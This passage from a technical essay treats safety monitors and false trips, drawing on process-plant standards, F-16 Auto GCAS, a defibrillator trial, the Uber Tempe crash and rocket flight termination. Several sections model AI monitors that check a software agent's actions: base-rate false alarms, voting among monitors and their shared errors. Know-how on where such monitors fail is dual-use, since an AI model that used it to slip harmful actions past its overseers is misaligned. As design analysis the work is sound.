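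The 5% in the example is a conventional assumption and may be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations, classified each failure as independent or as sharing a cause with others, and proposed new values for β. For process transmitters it proposed 15%, compared with 6% in the industry's data handbook. It proposed 12% instead of 5% for shutdown valves, and 20% instead of 5% for fire dampers. Some equipment groups had no common-cause failures on some installations and a great many on others.

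If 15% of the false signals in the worked example had a common cause, the average time between false trips under two-out-of-three voting would fall from 184 years to 65. But Hauge and colleagues counted only hidden failures that would cause missed demands, and these can have different causes from false trips. For instance, debris may jam a valve open but would not make it close by itself. Their study is good evidence that supposedly independent equipment often fails together, but it does not provide a value of β for false trips.

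The estimate also depends on how the formula treats shared failures. Ye's version assumes that a common cause always affects every channel. The PDS method allows for causes that affect only two of the three, which is still enough for a false trip under two-out-of-three voting. It therefore doubles the common-cause term, giving 0.01 false trips a year in the worked example, or about one a century. All these rates are far lower than the single channel's one per decade, but far higher than the one per 2,000 years that independent channels would achieve.

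### The duty to set a limit

IEC 61511 requires an estimate of the false-trip rate. Ye points out that the specification for each safety function must also state a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate". This requirement remains in place, because the set of documents that IEC (2026) published in February still contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment.

A limit on false trips can change the design. If the plant in the worked example limited false trips from its transmitters to one in 20 years, it could not use a single transmitter or one-out-of-two voting, even though one-out-of-two misses the fewest demands.

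Ye says that engineers often ignore this requirement. They concentrate on the probability of failure on demand because it determines the safety integrity level, and they associate false trips with "safe" failures. The standards provide no formulas for the false trip rate, and little other literature covers it. Lundteigen's course text also explains that safe failures get limited attention in safety analyses because their consequences are mainly economic. Ye gives more weight to how false trips affect safety, since operators who stop trusting a system may bypass it.

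One of the standards' measures, the safe failure fraction, can favour equipment that trips falsely. It is the share of a device's failures that are either safe or detected by its diagnostics. A valve with one hidden dangerous failure for every mistaken closure, which counts as a safe failure, has a safe failure fraction of 50%. If the valve closed by mistake nine times as often, the fraction would rise to 90%, but the valve would be just as likely to fail in an emergency. According to NTNU's solutions, the requirements may push designers towards this kind of valve.

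Some of the usual ways to improve protection do not reduce false trips. For example, testing a valve more often reveals hidden faults sooner, which reduces missed demands, but it does not change how often the valve closes by mistake.

### False trips for a busy software agent

The monitor on a pressurised tank may be needed once in ten years, and its false trips depend mostly on how long the equipment has been running. A monitor that checks every action of a software agent makes thousands of decisions a day, any of which could be wrong, so its false-trip rate depends on how busy the agent is.

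Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which one is harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These error rates are illustrative, but they would make the monitor 99.9% accurate overall. In an average day it produces

1 × 0.9 = 0.9 correct trips

9,999 × 0.001 = 10 false trips

The monitor trips falsely about 11 times for each correct trip, so someone who investigates a trip will find a harmful action only 8% of the time. It also misses one harmful action every ten days.

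This is a base-rate effect. Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that even a tiny error rate among them produces most of the trips. If p is the fraction of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of trips that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Better detection barely raises the share of trips that are correct. Even a monitor that caught every harmful action would produce ten false trips for each correct one. To make half the trips correct, designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 harmless actions to about one in 11,000.

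The ratio also gets worse as the agent gets safer:

| Harmful actions | Correct trips a day | False trips a day | False trips per correct trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 1 a day | 0.9 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 days | 0.009 | 10 | 1,100 |

If developers train an agent to cause harm less often, a larger share of the same monitor's trips will be false alarms. Buyers therefore cannot judge how credible a monitor's trips will be from its error rates alone. This is not a reason to prefer a more dangerous agent, because the monitor also misses fewer harmful actions when the agent is safer.

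Ten false trips a day is 3,650 a year, compared with 0.1 for a single transmitter in the worked example. To match the transmitter, the AI monitor could wrongly flag only one in about 36 million harmless actions.

The false trips may not be spread evenly through the day. Software agents often repeat the same command, and a monitor that wrongly trips on it once will probably do so again. All ten might come from one routine job that deletes temporary files. The Poisson model would then fit poorly, because the false trips would not be independent. A shared cause can make them easier to fix, since correcting one mistake would remove all ten, but a new routine job could also suddenly produce hundreds.

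### Voting among AI monitors

Since voting works so well for transmitters, a developer might run three AI monitors and block an action only if at least two flag it. The calculation is slightly different because all three monitors evaluate the same action, with no repair period during which a second fault can arrive. The rate of false trips therefore depends on how often at least two monitors wrongly flag the same action.

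If the three monitors' errors were independent, the probability of two or more wrongly flagging a harmless action would be about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. The agent would have about one false trip a month instead of ten a day. Detection would also improve, from 90% to 97%, because two monitors could outvote one that missed the harm.

Monitors are unlikely to err independently if they use the same underlying model, were trained on similar data or receive the same incomplete record. For example, an agent may delete a folder called "customer backup" because its user asked it to. If all three monitors receive the command but not the request, they may all flag the deletion, just as three ultraviolet detectors facing the same welder would all report a fire.

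The next table roughly estimates the effect with the method for common-cause failures. In it, a given share of each monitor's errors affects all three monitors at once, and the rest are independent.

| Share of errors in common | False trips a day | Harmful actions detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 97% |
| 50% | 5 | 94% |
| All | 10 | 90% |

Even a 5% overlap makes false trips about 18 times as frequent as with independent monitors, though still much rarer than a single monitor's ten a day. With a 50% overlap, three monitors only halve the false trips. Adding more monitors of the same kind would hardly help, because they would all share most of the remaining errors.

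A developer should measure how often each monitor is wrong and how often the monitors are wrong about the same actions. If they often make the same mistakes, a different kind of monitor will probably help more than another copy of an existing one. One monitor might read the agent's commands, another might compare them with the user's request, and a third might apply fixed rules about which files the agent may touch.

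Different monitors also miss different hazards, which is a problem when they must agree to trigger a halt. Requiring an ultraviolet and an infrared flame detector to agree would prevent false trips from welding. But Lundteigen notes that infrared detectors are poorly suited to pure hydrogen fires, so the pair could miss a fire that the ultraviolet detector would have caught alone. The pair would also respond more slowly, because an infrared detector takes three to five seconds and an ultraviolet one takes less than 25 milliseconds. Similarly, if only the monitor that reads the user's request can detect that a deletion is unauthorised, requiring two monitors to agree will let the deletion through.

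## What a false trip costs and where to set the threshold

Most ways of preventing false trips also cause a few more missed demands, as the pair of flame detectors would. To decide how far to reduce false trips, a designer has to estimate the consequences of each kind of error.

### Four kinds of cost

The most visible cost is lost output. *The True Cost of Downtime* (Siemens, 2024) put an hour of unplanned downtime at about $36,000 for a large consumer-goods plant and $2.3 million for a large car plant. Siemens sells maintenance software, so it has an interest in high figures, and its survey covers breakdowns of every kind. But the range helps explain why some plants will pay much more than others to avoid a false trip. A six-hour stop would cost $216,000 at the first plant and $13.8 million at the second. In the earlier worked example, replacing one transmitter with two-out-of-three voting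 prevented about 0.095 false trips a year, which would be worth about $20,000 a year to the first plant and $1.3 million to the second.

Stopping and restarting also wears out equipment by cooling and reheating it, and it can be dangerous because operators have to work through steps they rarely perform, sometimes with protections disabled. The Kuraray reactor was restarting when it released its ethylene. In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while restarting a unit, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. Both restarts came after maintenance, but a false trip also requires a restart. An often-quoted industry rule of thumb is that accidents are about five times as frequent during start-up as in normal running. If one restart in 10,000 led to a $500 million accident, each false trip would add $50,000 of expected harm to the lost output.

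Staff time matters most when false trips are frequent. The software agent in the earlier example caused ten a day. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to investigate each one and reset the agent, the false trips take up two and a half hours of staff time a day.

The last harm from a false trip, lost confidence in the monitor, depends on what people do afterwards. If they switch the monitor off, the harm includes every later accident it would have prevented.

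### The threshold rule

A monitor's evidence rarely settles whether a demand exists. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of a demand at p. Let C be the cost of a false trip, and let B be the harm that a correct trip averts, minus the cost of the stop itself. A trip then has an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

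p > C / (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the monitor should trip when a demand is more likely than not. If B is 99 times C, it should trip when the probability of a demand reaches 1%.

Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors. Doors that reopen for no reason delay passengers by a few seconds, and anyone in a hurry can usually take the stairs. If the delay costs 10 cents and a correct reopening prevents $1,000 of injury on average, the doors should reopen whenever the chance that someone is in the way exceeds about one in 10,000.

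For a fighter aircraft, the cost of a false trip changes during the mission. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports a projection that Auto GCAS would save 14 F-16s, ten people and $530 million, or about $38 million per aircraft. The table rounds this up to $50 million for B to allow for the pilot's life. The values of C are illustrative and leave out lost confidence.

| Phase of flight | Cost of a false trip | Threshold |
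|---|---|---|
| Training at medium altitude | $25,000 for a wasted exercise | 0.05% |
| Attack run in support of troops | $5 million for a failed attack | 9% |
| Refuelling behind a tanker | $200 million for a likely collision | 80% |

A monitor with one fixed threshold would trip too rarely in the first phase or far too often in the last. Auto GCAS handles refuelling more simply, by not activating.

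A monitor can often wait before deciding whether to trip, which the rule doesn't account for. Most dives end when the pilot pulls up, so a dive is weak evidence of a coming crash while there is plenty of height left. If the pilot still hasn't acted at the last moment when a recovery would work, a crash is almost certain without a trip. Waiting until then avoids most false trips without missing demands, if the monitor's predictions are accurate and the fallback works.

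The rule also requires p to be a real probability. An AI monitor may give an action a danger score of 0.9 when only 8% of actions with that score are harmful. The monitor's developer has to compare scores with outcomes before using the formula.

A monitor can be worth having even when most of its trips are false. The software agent's monitor averaged 0.9 correct trips and ten false trips a day. If each false trip costs $25 of an engineer's time, the monitor pays for itself once the average harmful action it stops would have done more than about $280 of damage.

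### A trial with implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms with rapid pacing or an electric shock. Sometimes it treats other fast rhythms by mistake, an error cardiologists call inappropriate therapy. *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss, Schuger and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised trial, MADIT-RIT, that tested whether the devices should be slower to act. The trial enrolled 1,500 patients who were at risk of a dangerous rhythm but had not yet had one, and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

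| Setting | When the device treats (heart rate in beats per minute) | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199 after 2.5 seconds; 200 or more after 1 second | 20% | 34 of 514 |
| High rate | 200 or more after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 16 of 500 |
| Delayed | 170–199 after 60 seconds; 200–249 after 12 seconds; 250 or more after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 21 of 486 |

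The high-rate and delayed settings, which both trigger therapy less readily than the conventional one, each cut inappropriate therapy by more than three-quarters. The death rate was 55% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%). It was 44% lower with the delayed setting, but the confidence interval just included no difference.

The share of patients who received at least one correct treatment also fell, from 22% with the conventional setting to 9% in the high-rate group and 6% in the delayed group. Since deaths did not rise, many of the treatments avoided were probably unnecessary because the rhythm would have stopped by itself. This means that B in the threshold rule was smaller than it seemed. A designer who counts every correct trip as an accident prevented would overestimate B in the same way.

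The trial is unusually strong evidence that a monitor that intervenes less readily can be safer, because it assigned patients to settings at random. But the mortality result rests on only 71 deaths, and the trial did not establish why fewer patients died. The patients also had no previous dangerous rhythm, so demands on the monitor were relatively rare. The best setting may be different for someone who has already survived such a rhythm.

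The analogy with other monitors is also limited. Many fast heart rhythms end without treatment, but an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot will not level off by itself. And patients could not simply switch off the device after an unwelcome shock, so the trial provides little evidence about lost confidence. The F-16 provides better evidence.

### The warnings that F-16 pilots ignored

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to Fabara, the U.S. Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, and 24 people died in them.

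Before Auto GCAS, the Air Force had tried to prevent ground collisions by warning pilots. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems. The accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The systems often warned pilots too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, likewise identified excessive nuisance warnings as the technology's main limitation at the time, because pilots soon learned to ignore them.

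*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and that a disoriented pilot may misunderstand it or carry out the wrong manoeuvre. Auto GCAS therefore had to act without the pilot, as well as avoid annoying pilots with false alarms.

Engineers began work on automatic recovery in the 1980s and had a working system by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so it could not show how often accidents happened. When he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated. He calculated that each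 dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft.

Pilots also had to accept a system that took the controls away from them. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of presentation slides, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community".

### How Auto GCAS got its threshold

The designers ranked their requirements in an order that seems backwards for a safety system:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
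2. *Do not interfere.* Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

The first requirement explains why Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is too high relative to the airflow. A pull-up in those conditions could cause a loss of control. The pilot can also interrupt any recovery.

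To make the second requirement precise, the designers needed to know when pilots would consider a recovery premature. In a 1995 study described by Hobbs and colleagues, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. Each pilot started an aggressive recovery when he reached the limit of his comfort, then rated its timing and his anxiety. According to Lyons and colleagues, the anxiety ratings helped identify runs where a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than he intended.

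The researchers measured the result as "time available", which is how long the pilot could continue before starting a recovery and still just clear the ground. The study led to a criterion of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS starts a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available, the recovery does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Earlier systems had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide to how urgent a recovery is. An F-16 flying at 400 knots (206 m/s) in a 30-degree dive loses about 103 metres of height a second, or 154 metres in 1.5 seconds. In a 5-degree descent at the same speed, it loses only 27 metres in that time. A fixed margin of 154 metres would constantly interrupt low flying, while a margin of 27 metres would leave only about a quarter of a second in the steep dive.

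Burns told Air Force Magazine that her team designed the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available. That is later than the pilots' limit and too late for most people to react, but a computer still can. In the steep dive, it leaves a margin of 26 to 82 metres. Tripping this late makes false trips rarer, but it requires accurate maps, reliable navigation and a recovery that works the first time.

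Pilots can choose between two protection levels. The "norm" mode has safety margins suitable for most flying. The "min" mode has smaller margins, and so gives less protection, because the normal margins would cause nuisance trips during very low flight. This is a practical way to change the threshold with the phase of the mission, but it relies on the pilot to choose the right mode.

Pilots can also turn the whole system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this option made pilots trust the system more. It also made false trips more serious. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic recovery when no collision was imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

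According to Shapiro, the test aircraft had made 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by late 2010. The last flight crossed the desert and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada to practise recoveries and check for false fly-ups. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports that a Lockheed engineer on board saw the aircraft kick up dust from the desert floor without a nuisance activation.

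Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked its familiar recovery manoeuvre and the two arrowheads on the cockpit display that move towards each other as a recovery approaches. These pilots were experienced and had seen the system work many times, so an ordinary squadron might have been harder to convince.

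Pilots could also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that they might use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground, or take more risks because they expect the system to save them. The monitor would then have to intervene more often, and even a very good monitor sometimes fails to.

### Twelve years in service

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on F-16s in September 2014, and the system saved its first pilot that November during a steep attack on a ground target. He was conscious and pulled harder than the automatic recovery, reaching seven g. According to Air Force Magazine, he cleared the ground by 1,680 feet, roughly 1,300 feet more than the automatic recovery alone would have given him.

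By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes this count to Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pilot counts already exceed the ten that the Air Force expected to save over the remaining life of its F-16s.

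The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and the U.S. Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

These figures are strong evidence that Auto GCAS prevents crashes, because in each case the aircraft was moments from the ground. They are weaker evidence about where to set the threshold, because they leave out how often the system trips falsely in ordinary service and how many pilots fly with it switched off. The comparison with the six warning systems does not isolate the threshold's effect either, since Auto GCAS differs from them both in avoiding nuisances and in flying the aircraft itself.

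### Should non-interference rank above protection?

The designers used their order of priorities to limit how Auto GCAS could prevent collisions, then tried to prevent as many as possible within those limits. Taken literally, the order would favour a system that never acts, since it could neither cause harm nor interfere.

The threshold rule shows why this made sense when pilots could switch the monitor off. On direct costs alone, a monitor on a training flight should trip when the chance of a crash exceeds 0.05%. But Auto GCAS has saved about one aircraft a year, so if one false fly-up led every F-16 pilot to switch it off for a year, the expected loss would be another aircraft and perhaps its pilot, or $50 million. C would then be about as large as B, and the threshold would rise to about 50%. If only one pilot in a fleet of 600 aircraft switched it off for a year, the threshold would rise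 to 0.2%. The case for a reluctant monitor therefore depends heavily on how pilots react to false trips and how quickly stories of them spread.

The share of crashes prevented also depends on how much the monitor is on. Lyons and colleagues say that Auto GCAS was designed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened in the past. If a more sensitive version could prevent all of them, but pilots switched it off for 10% of their flying, it would prevent only about 90%, fewer than the original would if always left on.

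The same ranking would be wrong for lift doors, where false trips do little harm and passengers cannot disable the sensor. It would also be harder to defend when the people a monitor annoys are not the ones it protects. An F-16 pilot who switches off Auto GCAS mainly risks his own life, so his comfort is a reasonable guide to the threshold. The manager of a chemical plant bears the burden of false trips, but the neighbours may bear much of the harm from a missed demand. A threshold based on what the manager finds tolerable would give too little weight to B. The same problem arises when a company's software agent handles other people's records.

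Waiting until the last moment also makes less sense when the fallback is unreliable. Auto GCAS can wait until less than a second remains because engineers have tested its pull-up more than a thousand times. A monitor that falls back on an untested database backup should trip earlier, even if that causes more false trips.

Light civil aircraft are an intermediate case. Their pilots make no attack runs, so an unnecessary climb usually does less harm than it would in a fighter, but it could still be dangerous near other traffic. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study sponsored by the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, recommends that regulators keep the probability of unsafe behaviour minimal while limiting nuisance trips. The study's experimental system had few nuisance trips in 53 flights, which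 included flying 500 feet above the ground. But those flights totalled only 61 hours, too few to show that false trips would be rare over years of service.

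## How much time a monitor has

Auto GCAS can wait until the last second because it detects the danger and starts recovering within a fraction of a second. Designers of slower monitors have to work out how late the monitor can trip and still prevent harm. They start from the time to harm, which is how long a dangerous deviation takes to cause harm if nothing intervenes. Process engineers call this the process safety time.

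### The time budget

A time budget divides the time to harm among everything that has to happen before the system is safe:

sensing + deciding + acting + recovery + margin ≤ time to harm

Acting means carrying out the trip, such as building up pressure in the brakes. Recovery is what the physical system does next, such as slowing down.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 60 metres from a wall, so its time to harm is three seconds. With 8 m/s² of braking, it needs 25 metres to stop. One possible budget is:

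| Stage | Time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing the wall | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| Deciding to trip | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Building up brake pressure | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| Margin | 1.25 s | 25 m |
| Braking | 1.25 s | 25 m |

The car takes 2.5 seconds to stop, but braking uses only 1.25 seconds of the budget. The budget depends on how late braking can begin, and the car would take longer to reach the wall once it started to slow.

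The first three stages add half a second of delay, during which the car keeps moving at full speed. If t is the delay, the trip distance becomes

d = vt + v² / (2a)

At 20 m/s, a half-second delay adds 10 metres to the stopping distance, so the monitor must trip 35 metres from the wall instead of 25. If the designer forgot the delay and left the trip point at 25 metres, braking would begin 15 metres from the wall and the car would hit it at about 13 m/s.

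Factories use similar reasoning to protect people who work at presses. A light curtain is a set of beams that stops the press when someone reaches through them. According to ABB's *Safety function response time*, the maximum response time of the safety system helps determine how far the curtain must be from the press.

### Average and worst-case delay

A monitor that takes 0.1 seconds per check on average might take 0.05 seconds on 99 checks out of 100 and five seconds on the other. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 2 metres during the average delay and 100 metres during the longest. If the designer allows only for the average delay, the monitor will be too late whenever a check is slow at a moment when the monitor needs to intervene.

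Slow checks may be more common when the monitor needs to intervene than at other times. An attack on a computer network can congest the monitor's connection, and an AI monitor may take longer to assess a complicated record than a routine one. Sampling also adds delay. If a sensor takes a reading every two seconds, a danger that begins just after one reading goes unnoticed for almost two seconds, although the average wait is one second.

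Process engineers therefore plan for the worst case. Siemens instructs them in *Configuring the safety program*, a manual on ManualsLib, to always assume the maximum response time and keep it below the process safety time. EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users, says in its definition *Process Safety Time* that the system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions.

Adding up every component's longest delay can be too pessimistic, since the components will rarely all be slow at once. U.S. rules for rocket launches have used a statistical method instead. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Time delay analysis* (2006) requires a mean delay and a distribution around it, covering tracking, data processing, displays, commands, the destruct equipment and the safety official's reaction time. A designer can use the distribution to choose a delay that the system will rarely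 exceed. But a distribution based on ordinary operation may leave out the delays that occur in an emergency.

If nobody knows how long a component might take, the designer can set a time limit and have the monitor trip when it expires. In Sha's sorting example, the system switches to the slow program when the fast one is late. The limit keeps the worst case within the time budget, but a slow component can then cause a false trip.

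### How much time a safety function may use

Under IEC 61511, the process safety time starts when something fails in the process or its control system. Much of that time may pass before a safety function has anything to detect. Ed Marszal, a member of the committee that writes the standard, gave an example in January 2025 on a podcast by Kenexis, his safety consultancy. A pump that supplies coolant to a reactor fails. The coolant takes some time to stop flowing, the reactor warms through its normal range, and the heat then has to pass through the metal sleeve around the temperature sensor. The safety function can start to respond only when the sensor reaches the trip point.

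Suppose the sensor reaches the trip point five minutes after the pump fails, and the reactor would burst a minute later. The process safety time, from the pump failure to the burst, is six minutes, but the safety function has only one minute to act. If the designer allowed it half of the process safety time, or three minutes, the monitor would act two minutes after the reactor burst.

Marszal said the committee planned to base the requirement on a new term, "maximum equipment response time", which covers only the usable part of the time. Some engineers already measure from the trip point. PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, uses "available response time" for the interval between the trip point and the failure.

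Kenexis usually specifies that a safety function must respond within ten seconds, with one second for the sensor, one for the logic solver and eight for the valve. Valves get the most time because they close at roughly an inch per second. A 30-inch valve might need 30 seconds, so engineers would have to confirm that the process allows that long.

Under a common rule of thumb, a safety function should use less than half the available time. Marszal rejects the rule and requires only that the whole function be fast enough. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls the figure "somewhat arbitrary" but explains that a margin allows for dirt, which can make valves stick and sensors respond more slowly. A function that is fast enough when new may therefore be too slow years later.

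Dearden measures the available time from the trip point and assumes that components slow down over the years. If a component's response time grows at a rate g per year, it is e^(gn) times as long after n years. He suggests using 0.5% a year for electrical equipment, 2% for sensors and valves in clean service, and 7% for equipment that is likely to foul, unless experience provides a better figure.

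Applied to the ten-second function over ten years, these assumptions give:

| Component | When new | After 10 years, clean valve | After 10 years, fouled valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 1 s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Logic solver | 1 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Valve | 8 s | 9.8 s | 16.1 s |
| Total | 10 s | 12 s | 18.4 s |

If the process allows 15 seconds, the function with the clean valve will still be fast enough after ten years, but the one with the fouled valve will not. The half rule would reject both. Dearden's method distinguishes between them, but it depends on growth rates that he offers only as starting points, so he recommends timing the equipment during its regular tests.

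### Waiting for confirmation

A monitor can avoid many false trips by waiting to see whether the evidence of danger persists. Suppose the car's sensor takes ten readings a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one reading out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, requiring several consecutive reports has this effect:

| Consecutive reports required | False trips | Trip distance at 20 m/s |
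|---|---|---|
| One | 36 an hour | 35 m |
| Two | One every 28 hours | 37 m |
| Three | One every 3 years of driving | 39 m |

Four extra metres would turn an unusable monitor into a very good one if all errors were brief. But a sensor that mistakes a plastic bag for a solid object will probably do so again in the next reading. Waiting removes brief errors but does little about persistent ones, just as voting does little about errors that all the channels share.

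Confirmation also helps when real dangers often end by themselves, as many fast heart rhythms did in the defibrillator trial. In both cases, the wait has to fit within the time available. A designer can make room for it by setting the monitor to trip further from the wall, but the monitor will then trip in more cases where the driver was about to brake. Without that extra distance, the wait uses up time needed for braking. A faster sensor or stronger brakes would make room for the wait without causing those extra trips.

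### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test automated driving killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
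|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle outside the SUV's path |
| 1.5 | It detects an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane and plans to steer around it |
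| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

The SUV hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. During the one-second wait, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. But the system did not alert her when the wait began. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact.

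Before the suppression began, the system had used 4.4 of its 5.6 seconds without recognising the emergency. It discarded the record of the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The NTSB's figures allow an estimate of how much the one-second wait mattered. When the wait began, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact. In police tests, the vehicle braked at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, so immediate full braking might just have prevented the collision. But Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about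 35 miles per hour. Removing the wait would have achieved little unless Uber also let the system brake harder and sooner.

The system was also designed not to brake at full force when doing so would only make a crash less severe. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be reasonable in an experimental system, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk.

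The SUV had another monitor, Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided her in 17 of them, often without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the SUV would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the car avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

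According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the SUV would have taken to stop. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors.

Uber gradually removed the suppression and reported no increase in false emergency braking. However, it had also improved the software and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, so this does not show that the original system could have done without the suppression. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough that the response did not have to be extreme.

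### Two rocket flights

Rockets carry flight termination systems that stop the engines or break up the rocket if it threatens people on the ground. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) explains that when tracking data disappears, safety officials cannot tell whether the rocket is flying normally, has already broken up, or is heading off course. Ending a normal flight would create unnecessary danger from debris, but an off-course rocket may soon threaten a town.

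Under the FAA's guidance, a countdown starts when all tracking data is lost, and the flight must end if the data does not return in time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Data loss flight time and planned safe flight state analyses* (2010) sets the countdown to the shortest time in which a rocket could move from normal flight to a position where its debris endangers a protected area.

In May 2017, such a countdown ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron. Four minutes after launch, when the rocket was at an altitude of 224 kilometres and on course to reach orbit, a contractor's ground equipment temporarily lost contact with it, and officials ended the flight. A company statement carried by SpaceNews says the contractor had failed to enable error correction on a device that translated radio signals into tracking data. The Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab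 test flight in May, review says* (2017) reports that Electron's termination system shuts down the engines.

This was a false trip, although the officials followed their procedures and could not safely wait indefinitely. Rocket Lab's equipment was still receiving good data that showed the rocket on course. If the officials had been able to use that data, they could have confirmed the rocket was safe without taking longer. A second, independent source of evidence can sometimes be a better way to reduce false trips than a longer wait.

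SpaceX's Starship left its expected path on its first full test flight in April 2023. Its automatic safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay", according to a letter from the FAA (2023) to the company. Jonathan O'Callaghan reports in the magazine Aerospace America that the delay was about 40 seconds. The detonators had fired, but Elon Musk said the tanks took far too long to rupture.

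A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to end a flight, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. On Starship, automation may have saved a few seconds on the decision, but the physical response took about ten times as long as a human decision. A test that ended when the detonators fired would have missed this delay. The rocket was over the sea, and nobody was hurt.

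The FAA letter lists 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. OPB's *A ‘successful failure’* (2023) reports that SpaceX fitted larger explosive charges for the second flight in November 2023. The company said the automatic system triggered during that flight too, after controllers lost contact with the second stage.

### When a person fits the budget

A person can be part of the response if even a slow reaction leaves enough time for the system to recover. The person has to notice the problem, understand it, choose an action and carry it out, perhaps while dealing with other alarms.

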